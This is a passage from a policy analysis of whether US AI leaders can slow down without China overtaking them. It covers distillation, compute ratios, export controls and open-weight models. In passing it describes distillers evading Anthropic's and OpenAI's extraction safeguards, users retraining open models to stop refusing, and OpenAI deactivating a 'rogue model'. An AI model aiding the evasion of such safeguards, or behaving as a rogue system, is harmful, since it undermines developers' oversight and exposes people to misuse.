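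CNAS (2026), a think tank in Washington, describes how the gains from distilling an American model spread from one Chinese developer to the rest, which is easier when the first publishes its weights. A ban that stopped most Chinese developers from using American models directly could therefore achieve little if one of them could still use those models.

Methods spread as well as outputs. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, this can happen when researchers talk to each other, move to companies with less compute, or reconstruct an advance from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Just knowing that something is possible can also help. Several other companies built reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1, its first.

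Followers can also save money by waiting for specialised datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks with automatic scoring) to become cheaper. In a hypothetical example from ChinaTalk, one of two identical companies waits and pays a tenth of the price for the same training results, which leaves it money to spend on something else.

Finally, a follower can steal methods or a model's weights. Slowing training and delaying release affect these channels differently.

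| Channel | If leaders train more slowly | If leaders only release later |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Better models to copy appear less often | The same models appear, but later |
| Published or leaked methods | There are fewer new methods to learn | Staff can still spread methods before a release |
| Cheaper second-hand data | Leaders may buy less new data, leaving vendors less to resell | Little changes |
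| Theft of weights | There are fewer strong models to steal | Thieves can still take unreleased models |

Leaders also influence what followers choose to build. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a source familiar with DeepSeek says that without ChatGPT, the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now. According to the same article, Chinese equivalents tend to arrive four to six months after OpenAI or Anthropic releases a new kind of model. If the leaders slowed down, a follower that relies on them to show which ideas work would have to make more of its own mistakes.

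### The Institute for Progress estimate

The most explicit attempt to put drafting into months comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. ChinaTalk gives its steps as follows:

1. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, that advantage should put the American companies about 13 months ahead.
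3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. IFP based this on the limited experimental evidence, including DeepSeek's work with its R1 model.

That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to what people observe. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* also puts the Chinese lag at 6.5 months, across dozens of tests.

The estimate translates into the catch-up model only if we assume that drafting always closes half of the gap that the follower's own resources would leave. The follower's capability is then the average of its unaided level and the leader's level. If the leader slows to a fraction s of its old speed, the follower moves at 0.5 + 0.5s, which is the catch-up model with a = 0.5. More generally, a is the actual lag divided by the lag without drafting.

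Each step could be wrong, and the compute ratio is an estimate. If the ratio is nine to one, as Parrack reports, the same conversion gives a gap of about ten months without drafting, and *a* rises to about 0.63.

The conversion from compute to months is more doubtful. If 16 times as much compute is worth 13 months, what a developer can do with its compute grows about thirteenfold a year. That growth has to include both more chips and better methods, because a follower can use either to make up for its shortage. The contribution of better methods is hard to measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some common assumptions could change some estimates by close to a factor of ten.

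*Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates a much faster rate, with the compute needed to match an existing level of capability falling sixtyfold in a year. A commenter objected that the result depends on including Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison.

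The table keeps the ratio at 16 and the actual lag at 6.5 months, and changes only the speed of growth.

| Combined growth per year | Lag without drafting | Implied a |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 16 months | 0.41 |
| 13 times (IFP's figures) | 13 months | 0.5 |
| 30 times | 9.8 months | 0.66 |
| 60 times | 8.1 months | 0.8 |

If followers can improve their efficiency very fast, most of their success needs no further explanation, and drafting matters less.

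There is also little evidence behind the estimate for distillation. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a DeepSeek experiment in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it was trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. This shows that distillation can work extremely well, but DeepSeek was teaching a weak model and had full access to the stronger one's output. A Chinese company copying Claude already has a strong model and may see only part of Claude's reasoning, so it gains less from each example and has more difficulty collecting them.

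Researchers also disagree about how much distillation adds compared with reinforcement learning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a machine-learning paper, notes conflicting results from tests of each method separately. Developers increasingly combine the two.

IFP's remainder agrees with the observed lag, which is reassuring, but other explanations would also fit. For example, Chinese companies might use compute more efficiently. ChinaTalk finds that unconvincing as a general explanation, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and American companies also learn from Chinese discoveries. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan argued that distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress and pointed to genuine innovations. The usual example is DeepSeek's new ways of making models more efficient.

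Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, takes the steadiness of the Chinese lag as a sign of distillation. This inference is weak because, by IFP's own reasoning, a constant compute ratio would produce a constant lag even without copying.

Beren (2026) disagrees most clearly in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He accepts that data from frontier models gives a developer a very good start in teaching a model to reason. But he thinks distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, and that losing access to American models would not slow it substantially. He gives no number, but his view implies that *a* is well above 0.5. He considers only distillation, so his argument doesn't address how much followers gain from methods, cheap data and theft.

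### How much Chinese companies have copied

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of large distillation campaigns. Helen Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told a Senate committee that the campaigns involved over 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to ChinaTalk, one of the companies, MiniMax, made about 13 million of those exchanges and focused on agentic coding.

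The numbers in Anthropic's September report were much larger. Five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, according to Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk puts Alibaba's campaign at 151 million exchanges, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. Xiaomi gathered customers' coding sessions.

These counts come from Anthropic, which sells the models that the companies copied and wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so it has an interest in making the copying look serious. The rise between February and September may also reflect better detection. The number of messages is a poor guide to their value, because a single coding task can take hundreds of messages while a useful mathematics example may need only one.

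The accused companies dispute some of the claims. The White House said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data illicitly obtained from American companies, using banned American chips in Thailand. Moonshot replied that K3 was released only 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, which was too little time to train such a model, according to ignacyr's *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*. This is a fair answer to the claim that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot distilled earlier Claude models or used Fable 5 in the last stages of training.

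In both of Anthropic's disclosures, one company accounted for most of the copying, so dependence on distillation seems to vary a lot between companies. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* suggests one reason is that start-ups are desperate for good data, while laboratories inside large companies can use data from their other products, as Google can with YouTube. It added that Anthropic had not caught any of the large companies distilling. The Alibaba campaign has since undermined that part of the argument, although a company may copy a great deal without needing to.

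By contrast, Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok owner ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. One reported motive was to avoid angering the White House. AI Under Heaven cites another from the Chinese outlet LatePost, which paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but that "it will be difficult to truly surpass" the leaders that way.

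### Whether the leaders can stop it

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning because it is especially useful for training. They also use classifiers to detect attempts to extract it, and they check any reasoning that customers send back to their systems. Anthropic has begun to charge for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses to answer them, which makes failed attempts expensive.

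Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. The measures might also reduce Anthropic's revenue by 5–7%, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover hidden reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in less than 1%.

A 99% reduction from 180 million messages would still leave 1.8 million, more than twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's experiment. Anthropic can also count only the copying it detects, so if distillers moved to routes it can't see, its figures would fall even though the copying continued. Chinese intermediaries already resell access to Claude through servers abroad, and some sell their users' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new safeguards.

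A follower may not need the leading model's original reasoning. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models trained on those reconstructions improved greatly.

Hiding a model's reasoning does the least to prevent copying when the model works as an agent. When a developer uses Claude to write software, Claude has to tell the developer's computer which file to edit and which test to run, so those instructions are visible. A Chinese company can record every action and the finished code. It can then run the code to check it, train its own model on the sequences that worked, and improve that model with reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk considers agentic coding the area where Chinese companies have drafted behind the leaders most.

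If the countermeasures work and drafting is as valuable as IFP thinks, Chinese developers should start to fall further behind in the next few generations of models. It would still be hard to tell whether the countermeasures were the cause, because the restrictions on rented chips came at about the same time. Zhipu has reportedly postponed releases for lack of chips, while DeepSeek is struggling with the new obstacles to distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

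### What happens when leaders hold back new models

Delaying a model's release hinders followers more than hiding its reasoning does, because a follower can't record the actions of a model that only its maker can use. ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and that American companies then keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months. Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap between the two sides' public models might not change much, while the American companies would have better models in private.

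In the catch-up model, the result depends on a. Suppose a follower is 6.5 months behind, and American companies switch from releasing models as soon as they finish them to holding every model for six months, while still training at full speed. The part of the follower's progress that comes from drafting then arrives six months later, and the rest is unaffected.

| Value of a | Follower's lag behind private models | Follower's lag behind public models |
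|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 0.75 | 8 months | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 9.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 0 | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |

These figures apply once the follower has learned all it can from older models. The last row corresponds to ChinaTalk's illustration, in which the public balance stays the same. If a is 0.5, the follower falls three months further behind in reality but appears to get three months closer. American politicians who saw only the public models might conclude that China was catching up and end the delay while it was widening the real lead.

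The private lag does not shrink in any row, so within this model delaying a release can't put a follower in the lead, although lost revenue could slow the American companies later. In *America First*, mtslive similarly imagines American companies coordinating a slowdown without losing their lead, partly because progress in open models elsewhere would probably slow too. The author calls this speculation.

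The table assumes that nobody outside the company can use the model. That is unlikely to stay true for six months if the company gives important customers early access, as American companies did with restricted models in 2026. Those customers would see the agent's actions, and anyone who got into their accounts could copy those actions. A few vetted customers are much easier to watch than the general public, so partial access would weaken the effect of a delay but not remove it. A delay also would not protect against a spy who can steal an unreleased model.

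### What values of a the evidence allows

Several people have estimated how far behind China would be without drafting or distillation. Dividing the actual lag by each estimate gives a value for *a*.

| Source | Actual lag | Lag without drafting or distillation | Implied a |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 months | About 12 months | 0.33 to 0.67 |
| ChinaTalk, using IFP's estimate | 6 to 7 months | 13 to 14 months | About 0.5 |
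| Saif Khan | 3 to 6 months | Almost double | A little over 0.5 |
| Chhabra | 6 to 9 months | About 18 months | 0.33 to 0.5 |

Hindustan Times reports the estimate from Khan, who works at the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington. Chhabra, who works for Anthropic, gave his estimate in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. The AI Futures figure is the time China would need to catch up if the US halted completely, which gives the same ratio in the model.

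The estimates agree quite well, but they aren't independent because they all draw on the same few experiments and disclosures. Anthropic also has an interest in a high estimate for distillation. It has claimed that the United States could gain a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stopped distillation and closed the loopholes in chip controls, but that figure combines two policies, so it can't be used to estimate *a*.

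Dividing the lags is correct only if drafting closes a constant share of the gap. There are two other possibilities for a follower that is 6.5 months behind but would be 13 months behind on its own.

Drafting might instead keep the follower a fixed 6.5 months ahead of where its own development would put it, for as long as there is something to copy. If the leader stopped, the follower would draw level in 6.5 months, as though a were 1. It would then have nothing better to copy, so it would stay level until its own development caught up in month 13, and only then take the lead. Hindustan Times compares China to a water-skier, who can sometimes move faster than the boat but never overtakes it. The follower here would eventually overtake the leader, but no sooner than if a were 0.5.

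The gains from drafting might also last. A company that has distilled a strong coding model can keep using it to write software and run experiments after the leader has stopped. CNAS warns that Chinese developers "lock in gains" with each generation they distil, and notes MiniMax's claim that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training. If followers kept all their gains and continued at their old speed, they would overtake a stopped leader after 6.5 months, and a would equal 1. That seems too pessimistic, since followers would still have less compute and would have to find new methods by themselves. But some of the gains surely last, so the true value of a is probably higher than simple division gives.

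A more practical reason to choose a higher value is that the followers are not all equally dependent on the leaders. If the leaders slow down, the start-ups that depend most on Claude will slow down with them. The follower that overtakes will be the one with the best research of its own, even if it is not the closest today. That might be ByteDance, which bans distilling others' models. Some followers may also have improved on what they copied. In *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, Lebovic (2026) disputes a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests, citing the cybersecurity ability of GLM 5.1 as a counterexample.

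The evidence is consistent with values of a from about 0.4 to 0.8, most likely somewhat above 0.5. It doesn't support a = 1, the assumption behind the claim that a slowdown gains only the length of the lead, because even Beren grants that distillation helps. Nor does it support a value low enough for a six-month lead to allow a slowdown of many years.

If a leader with a 6.5-month lead slows to half speed, a follower would catch up after about 33 months if a is 0.4, 26 months if it is 0.5 and 16 months if it is 0.8. If a were 1, it would take 13 months. IFP's advice follows from the same arithmetic. In its August 2026 report on automated AI research, it recommends that the US government help companies counter distillation to extend the American lead and gain more time to manage the risks.

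## Whether followers with less compute can overtake a leader that has slowed

Once a follower catches up with the leader, it has nothing left to copy, so it advances only as fast as its own research allows. The catch-up model gives the date when the follower catches up but does not cover what happens afterwards.

Epoch AI considers three ways a developer could make up for having less compute than its rivals: inventing better methods, reproducing methods that others invent, or training on the output of others' models. Only invention could put the developer ahead. According to AI Under Heaven, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, similarly warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation.

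Developing new methods also takes compute. Epoch finds that AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, partly because researchers have to test whether a new method still works at a large scale. As AI takes over more of the research, compute will also determine how many AI systems a company can run as researchers.

A leader that kept all its chips on research would be hard to overtake. But many proposals for slowing AI development involve taking chips off research, and a leader that takes off enough will have less research compute than a follower with much less total compute.

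### What the compute ratios count

Estimates of the American advantage in compute range from about 3:1 to about 50:1, largely because people count different things. Parrack compares national totals, as do RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the writer Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* and the researcher Lennart Heim in ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts chips without adjusting for how powerful they are. It projected 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China by the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and those Chinese companies rent abroad.

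| US to China | What the ratio compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 50 to 1 | AI computing power that each country makes | 80,000 Hours |
| About 16 to 1 | Compute that the leading labs can use, including rented chips | IFP, in ChinaTalk |
| About 10 to 1 | National totals | Heim, in ChinaTalk |
| About 9 to 1 | National totals | Parrack |
| About 7 to 1 | National totals | Wang, in Freedom Frequency |
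| About 6 to 1 | National totals, from shares of 77% and 12% | RAND |
| About 3.5 to 1 | One leading American lab and one Chinese counterpart | Parrack |
| About 3 to 1 | Number of chips | CSIS |

Some sources, including the 80,000 Hours episode, present the 16-to-1 figure as a national ratio, but ChinaTalk describes it as the ratio of compute available to the leading labs. The lab ratio can be higher than the national ratio if America's leading labs use a larger share of their country's chips than China's do.

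A ratio of 16 to 1 is harder to reconcile with Parrack's 3.5 to 1. Suppose that five American labs of equal size share 16 units of compute and the leading Chinese labs share one. Each American lab then has 3.2 units. For that to be 3.5 times what a Chinese lab has, the Chinese lab would need about nine-tenths of the leading Chinese labs' combined compute. That seems unlikely, so the two estimates probably disagree about the facts as well as the definitions. For planning a slowdown, 3.5 to 1 is the safer estimate because it gives the leader less room to slow down.

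### From compute to research speed

A lab with 3.5 times as much compute doesn't do research 3.5 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Parrack estimates that it would be about 1.9 times as fast as a lab with equally capable AI. That is close to a square root:

research speed ratio ≈ √(compute ratio), and √3.5 ≈ 1.9

Two equally capable and efficient labs with the same compute should advance at the same speed, so the leader could match the follower's research speed with 1/3.5, or about 29%, of its own research compute. The square-root relationship between compute and research speed affects only how much the leader slows down. With 29% of its research compute, it would still move at a little over half its old speed.

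| Research compute the leader keeps | Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Leader's speed relative to its old speed | Leader's speed relative to the follower's own research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1 | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 0.76 | 1.4 times |
| 29% | Equal | 0.53 | Equal |
| 16% | 0.56 times | 0.4 | 0.75 times |

In Larsen and Dean's example, the cut leaves a company with 30% of its original research compute, almost exactly enough to match the follower. Lifland and colleagues' plan would leave about 16% of that original amount, so the leader would do research more slowly than the follower.

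A follower whose own research is only as fast as the slowed leader's still catches up, because it can also draft while it is behind. On Parrack's figures, a follower working alone would advance at 1/1.9, or 53%, of the leader's full speed. That makes *a*, the share of its speed that a follower keeps if the leader stops, about 0.53, well within the range the evidence on drafting supports. If the leader is 6.5 months ahead and keeps 29% of its research compute, the follower draws level after about 26 months. It can then no longer draft, so it slows to the leader's speed and the two stay level.

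If the leader keeps only 16%, the follower catches up after about 20 months and then pulls ahead. The old leader could still recover by copying the follower or by putting its idle chips back to work. Epoch points out that companies with plenty of compute can copy those with less, especially when the smaller companies publish their models. At full speed, the old leader would gain almost half a month on the follower every month, so it could close a three-month gap in a little over six months. This assumes that both have equally capable AI. If AI did most of the research, a follower with the better model could partly make up for having fewer chips.

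IFP's method measures the effect of reduced compute in months of lead instead of speed. It implies that halving the leader's compute would shorten its lead by about three months, and cutting its compute to 29% of the original level would shorten it by about six. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years, while IFP's conversion would give about 11 months.

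The two methods give different long-run results. Under IFP's method, a follower whose compute stays at a constant fraction of the leader's also stays a constant time behind. Under Parrack's, a lab with less compute falls further behind every month unless it copies the leader. China's fairly steady lag is consistent with both, because Chinese companies do copy. Under either method, a follower with less research compute than the leader should not be able to overtake it without better research methods.

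A follower that caught up would still have far fewer chips to run its models on. Parrack argues that with nine times as much compute as China, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers, including some that defend against AI-assisted attacks. If China spent half its compute on research and one American lab matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. This advantage improves safety only if the leader's systems can defend against those of a less careful developer.

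### If China pooled its chips

The Chinese government could try to overtake the leaders by pooling several companies' chips in one project. CSIS argues that a country's total compute is a poor guide to whether it can compete, because China only needs to concentrate enough compute for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, and could possibly keep up as runs grew to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips.

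The 29% calculation would no longer hold if the followers pooled their compute. Suppose China has four equal labs and the leading American lab has 3.5 times as much compute as each of them. Together, the four have slightly more than the American lab. If the American lab kept only 29% of its compute for research, the pooled project would have four times as much and, by the square-root rule, would do research twice as fast.

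The United States could pool its own chips in response. With nine times China's compute, it could match a Chinese national project using about 11% of its total. Parrack's list of objections to the compute argument includes the possibility that China could pool its chips when the United States could not. A slowdown that relies on compute therefore needs either a plan for an American joint project or a rule that lets companies use more of their compute if China begins such a project.

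Pooling China's chips would also be hard, because they include several kinds of Nvidia and Huawei chips spread across many data centres. Training one model across distant sites is technically difficult, although CSIS says that Chinese developers reportedly do it already. Other companies couldn't use the project's chips to serve their customers, and the project couldn't count on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Hindustan Times reports that individual American technology giants have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. If so, even pooling all of China's chips might not match the supply of one American company.

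Since 2022, China has tried to coordinate its compute through a national network that works somewhat like an electricity grid. The network's target was 300 exaflops by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). CSIS estimated that five American developers would have about 30 times that much by the end of 2024. But the network is shared among many users, unlike a single project to build the most capable model. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* describes Chinese AI as a fiercely competitive commercial industry that outsiders mistake for a centrally planned one.

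A secret project would be harder to respond to. CSIS suggests that China could hide large clusters at aluminium smelters or near hydroelectric dams, where heavy electricity use would attract little attention. It also suggests that Americans might learn of a major advance one or two years late, which is longer than the whole American lead.

CSIS expects pooling older and smuggled chips to fail in the long run, because a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030. That forecast depends on American companies continuing to make their training runs larger. If a slowdown held the leaders' runs at their present size, a project using pooled chips would remain competitive for longer.

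### How efficiency gains help later developers

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling, which helps developers that arrive later. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this doesn't necessarily help them overtake. They write a model's performance *p* as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts the money into computing operations, and f_a converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. The result is two effects at once:

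- The access effect lets a developer reach a fixed level of performance for less money, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect lets a developer reach a higher level for the same money.

Suppose efficiency improves fourfold in a year. A developer with $25 million can then train a model that would have cost $100 million a year earlier, and a developer with $100 million can train one that would have cost $400 million. The smaller developer reaches the larger one's old level but is still behind. Pilz and colleagues therefore expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the companies that spend the most on compute and then to spread to others.

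They add that this advantage shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the largest developers have almost nothing left to gain and smaller ones can catch up. A legal ceiling on the leaders' capabilities would work similarly. The leaders would lose the performance effect while the followers kept the access effect, and a follower not covered by the law could exceed the ceiling with much less compute than the leader had. If a rule only reduced the leader's research compute, the leader would still benefit from better methods, so a follower would find it harder to overtake.

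How soon a follower could reach the ceiling depends on how fast efficiency improves, which nobody knows precisely. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the compute needed for one image-recognition task halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, which means efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year. The disputed estimate for language models discussed earlier was 60-fold a year. The table shows how long a follower with a fixed amount of compute would take to reach a level that a leader with more compute has just reached. The middle column uses an illustrative rate between the two estimates.

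| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | 2.5 times a year | 10 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 16 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 9 times | 29 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 16 times | 36 months | 14 months | 8 months |

These times would be shorter if the follower also bought more chips, and longer if the leaders' slowdown reduced the supply of better methods. Epoch observes that many of the most important advances, including the Transformer design behind modern language models and the first reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of compute. Some of these advances save more compute in larger training runs, so they most help the developers with the most compute.

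However, a shortage of chips can push developers to be more efficient. Epoch suggests that smaller companies may take bigger technical risks because a failed training run costs them less. It estimates DeepSeek-R1's training compute at about a tenth of a speculative figure for OpenAI's o1. Epoch still concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the whole difference, though it doesn't rule this out if there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning. But Epoch was considering leaders that hadn't slowed. If a leader with ten times the compute kept only 29% of it for research, the follower would have to make up about a threefold difference, which is much more plausible.

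### What export controls restrict

Export controls are in effect a slowdown policy for foreign followers that doesn't require their consent. The United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that officials revised the rules a year later to cover any chip that exceeded a limit on either total performance or performance density, so that buyers couldn't simply combine many smaller chips. The rules also cover sales to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

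Other restrictions apply further up the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours. Since December 2024, American rules have also banned selling China the fast memory that AI chips need.

The US has loosened some of the controls. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider applications to sell Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions including a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments at half the quantity sold to American customers. By 11 May, officials had licensed 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips, according to a congressional report described in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm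 hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026).

The Chinese government then blocked many of these chips itself, because it wanted companies to buy domestic ones. About 600,000 H200s were held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

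### Smuggling, renting and domestic chips

Despite the controls, 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the legal limits. Others obtained banned chips through smugglers, some of whom replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites a case in which federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China.

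A study reported in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models that suggest their developers trained them on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. The patterns can't show whether the developers smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

Renting became the largest source of advanced computing power for Chinese companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that couldn't lawfully buy the best chips could apparently rent time on them in other countries, and that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers of the chips. According to 80,000 Hours, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

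China's chip production is too small to replace these sources soon. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950DT, reaches 2 petaflops in its fastest mode, compared with 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the workload. Memory also limits production. Only about 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year use Chinese-made memory, and the rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

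China might find a way round these limits. In 2022 its largest chipmaker, SMIC, made more advanced chips than experts had thought possible with its older machines, and CSIS reports that Huawei is testing a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. But in *Why America Wins*, the AI Futures Project expects SMIC to still be catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years the group considers crucial for automating AI research.

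### Whether the controls have slowed Chinese developers

American export controls have clearly made chips scarcer in China. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% after American officials threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia and Malaysia began to require export permits. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories name a lack of compute as a main constraint, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic competes with these companies and campaigns for stricter controls, but the executives' complaints contradict their own government's position that the controls are futile.

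It is harder to show that this scarcity has slowed the progress of Chinese models. CNAS (2025) expected the controls to widen the gap in capabilities if technical trends continued. The Cipher Brief argues that the gap instead shrank from more than a year to two or three months. Most of the measurements described earlier put the lag higher, but they also show no clear increase before late 2026.

A steady lag doesn't prove that the controls failed. Epoch suspects that the lag has changed little because the compute ratio has changed little. Without controls, Chinese companies might have bought enough chips to narrow both the lag and the compute gap, and under strict enforcement they might have fallen further behind. The United States restricted chip sales but left renting largely open, so the record reflects leaky controls and is little guide to the effect of tight ones.

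### The rules in late 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule restricting the rental of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such a company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). It applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work.

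Foreign operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that report on the chips' use. The rule would cover an arrangement like the one with the suitcases, since 300 servers with eight chips each would hold 2,400 chips. But a company could try to avoid the rule by spreading its work over many unconnected sites, each below the limit. Those sites would be of little use for training one large model, though they could be enough for smaller experiments or for serving customers.

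The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS once advised that providing computing capacity didn't fall under the export regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. The House of Representatives passed that bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by May. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

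The first reported effects fit the rule's purpose. Besides the delay to Zhipu's releases, Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of excess computing capacity in Asia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China". The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. It will take several generations of models to tell whether the lag grows as a result of the rule.

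If the rule holds, the leaders could have much more room to slow down. Suppose *a* is still 0.53 and the leader, 6.5 months ahead, slows to half speed. If the follower then loses some of its compute, its research slows by a smaller percentage than the compute it loses, under the square-root rule.

| Compute the follower loses | Speed of its own research | Time until it draws level |
|---|---|---|
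| None | 0.53 | 25 months |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 34 months |
| Half | 0.37 | 59 months |

The table assumes that the follower benefits as much from the leader's work as before. Since distillation also takes compute, the controls could slow the follower more than the table shows. But the controls mainly limit new supplies of chips, and Chinese companies would keep those they already have.

Export controls lose value as China's own chips improve. Astral Codex Ten says Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to match American chip production. America's compute advantage could therefore support a slowdown of a year or two much more reliably than a decade-long one.

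## What open-weight releases do to a slowdown

Export controls can limit the number of developers able to train a powerful model, but any of those developers can give its model to everyone else by publishing the weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers behind the leaders routinely do this. A slowdown therefore has to deal with both the capabilities that are already public and those that developers may build next.

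### What changes once weights are public

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable worldwide for three weeks in 2026 after the US government tried to keep it from everyone but American citizens, according to Hindustan Times. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had permanently deactivated its rogue model, according to a journalist's notes that Mowshowitz reprints.

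Nobody can withdraw published weights. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) gives a Chinese ministry's figure of more than 10 billion downloads for the country's open models. The number of users must be far smaller, since one person or automated system can download a model many times, but a recall fails if even one copy survives. Developers have also used many of the copies to build new models. Xataka reports that Hugging Face holds 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Singapore's Sea-Lion V4, which specialises in South-East Asian languages, is also derived from Qwen.

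Safeguards are also weaker on an open model. A closed developer can screen requests, watch for misuse and close a customer's account. Someone who runs the weights on their own server avoids these controls, and can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Some open models refuse very little to begin with. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, unlike Qwen, refused none of the cybersecurity questions in a test by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

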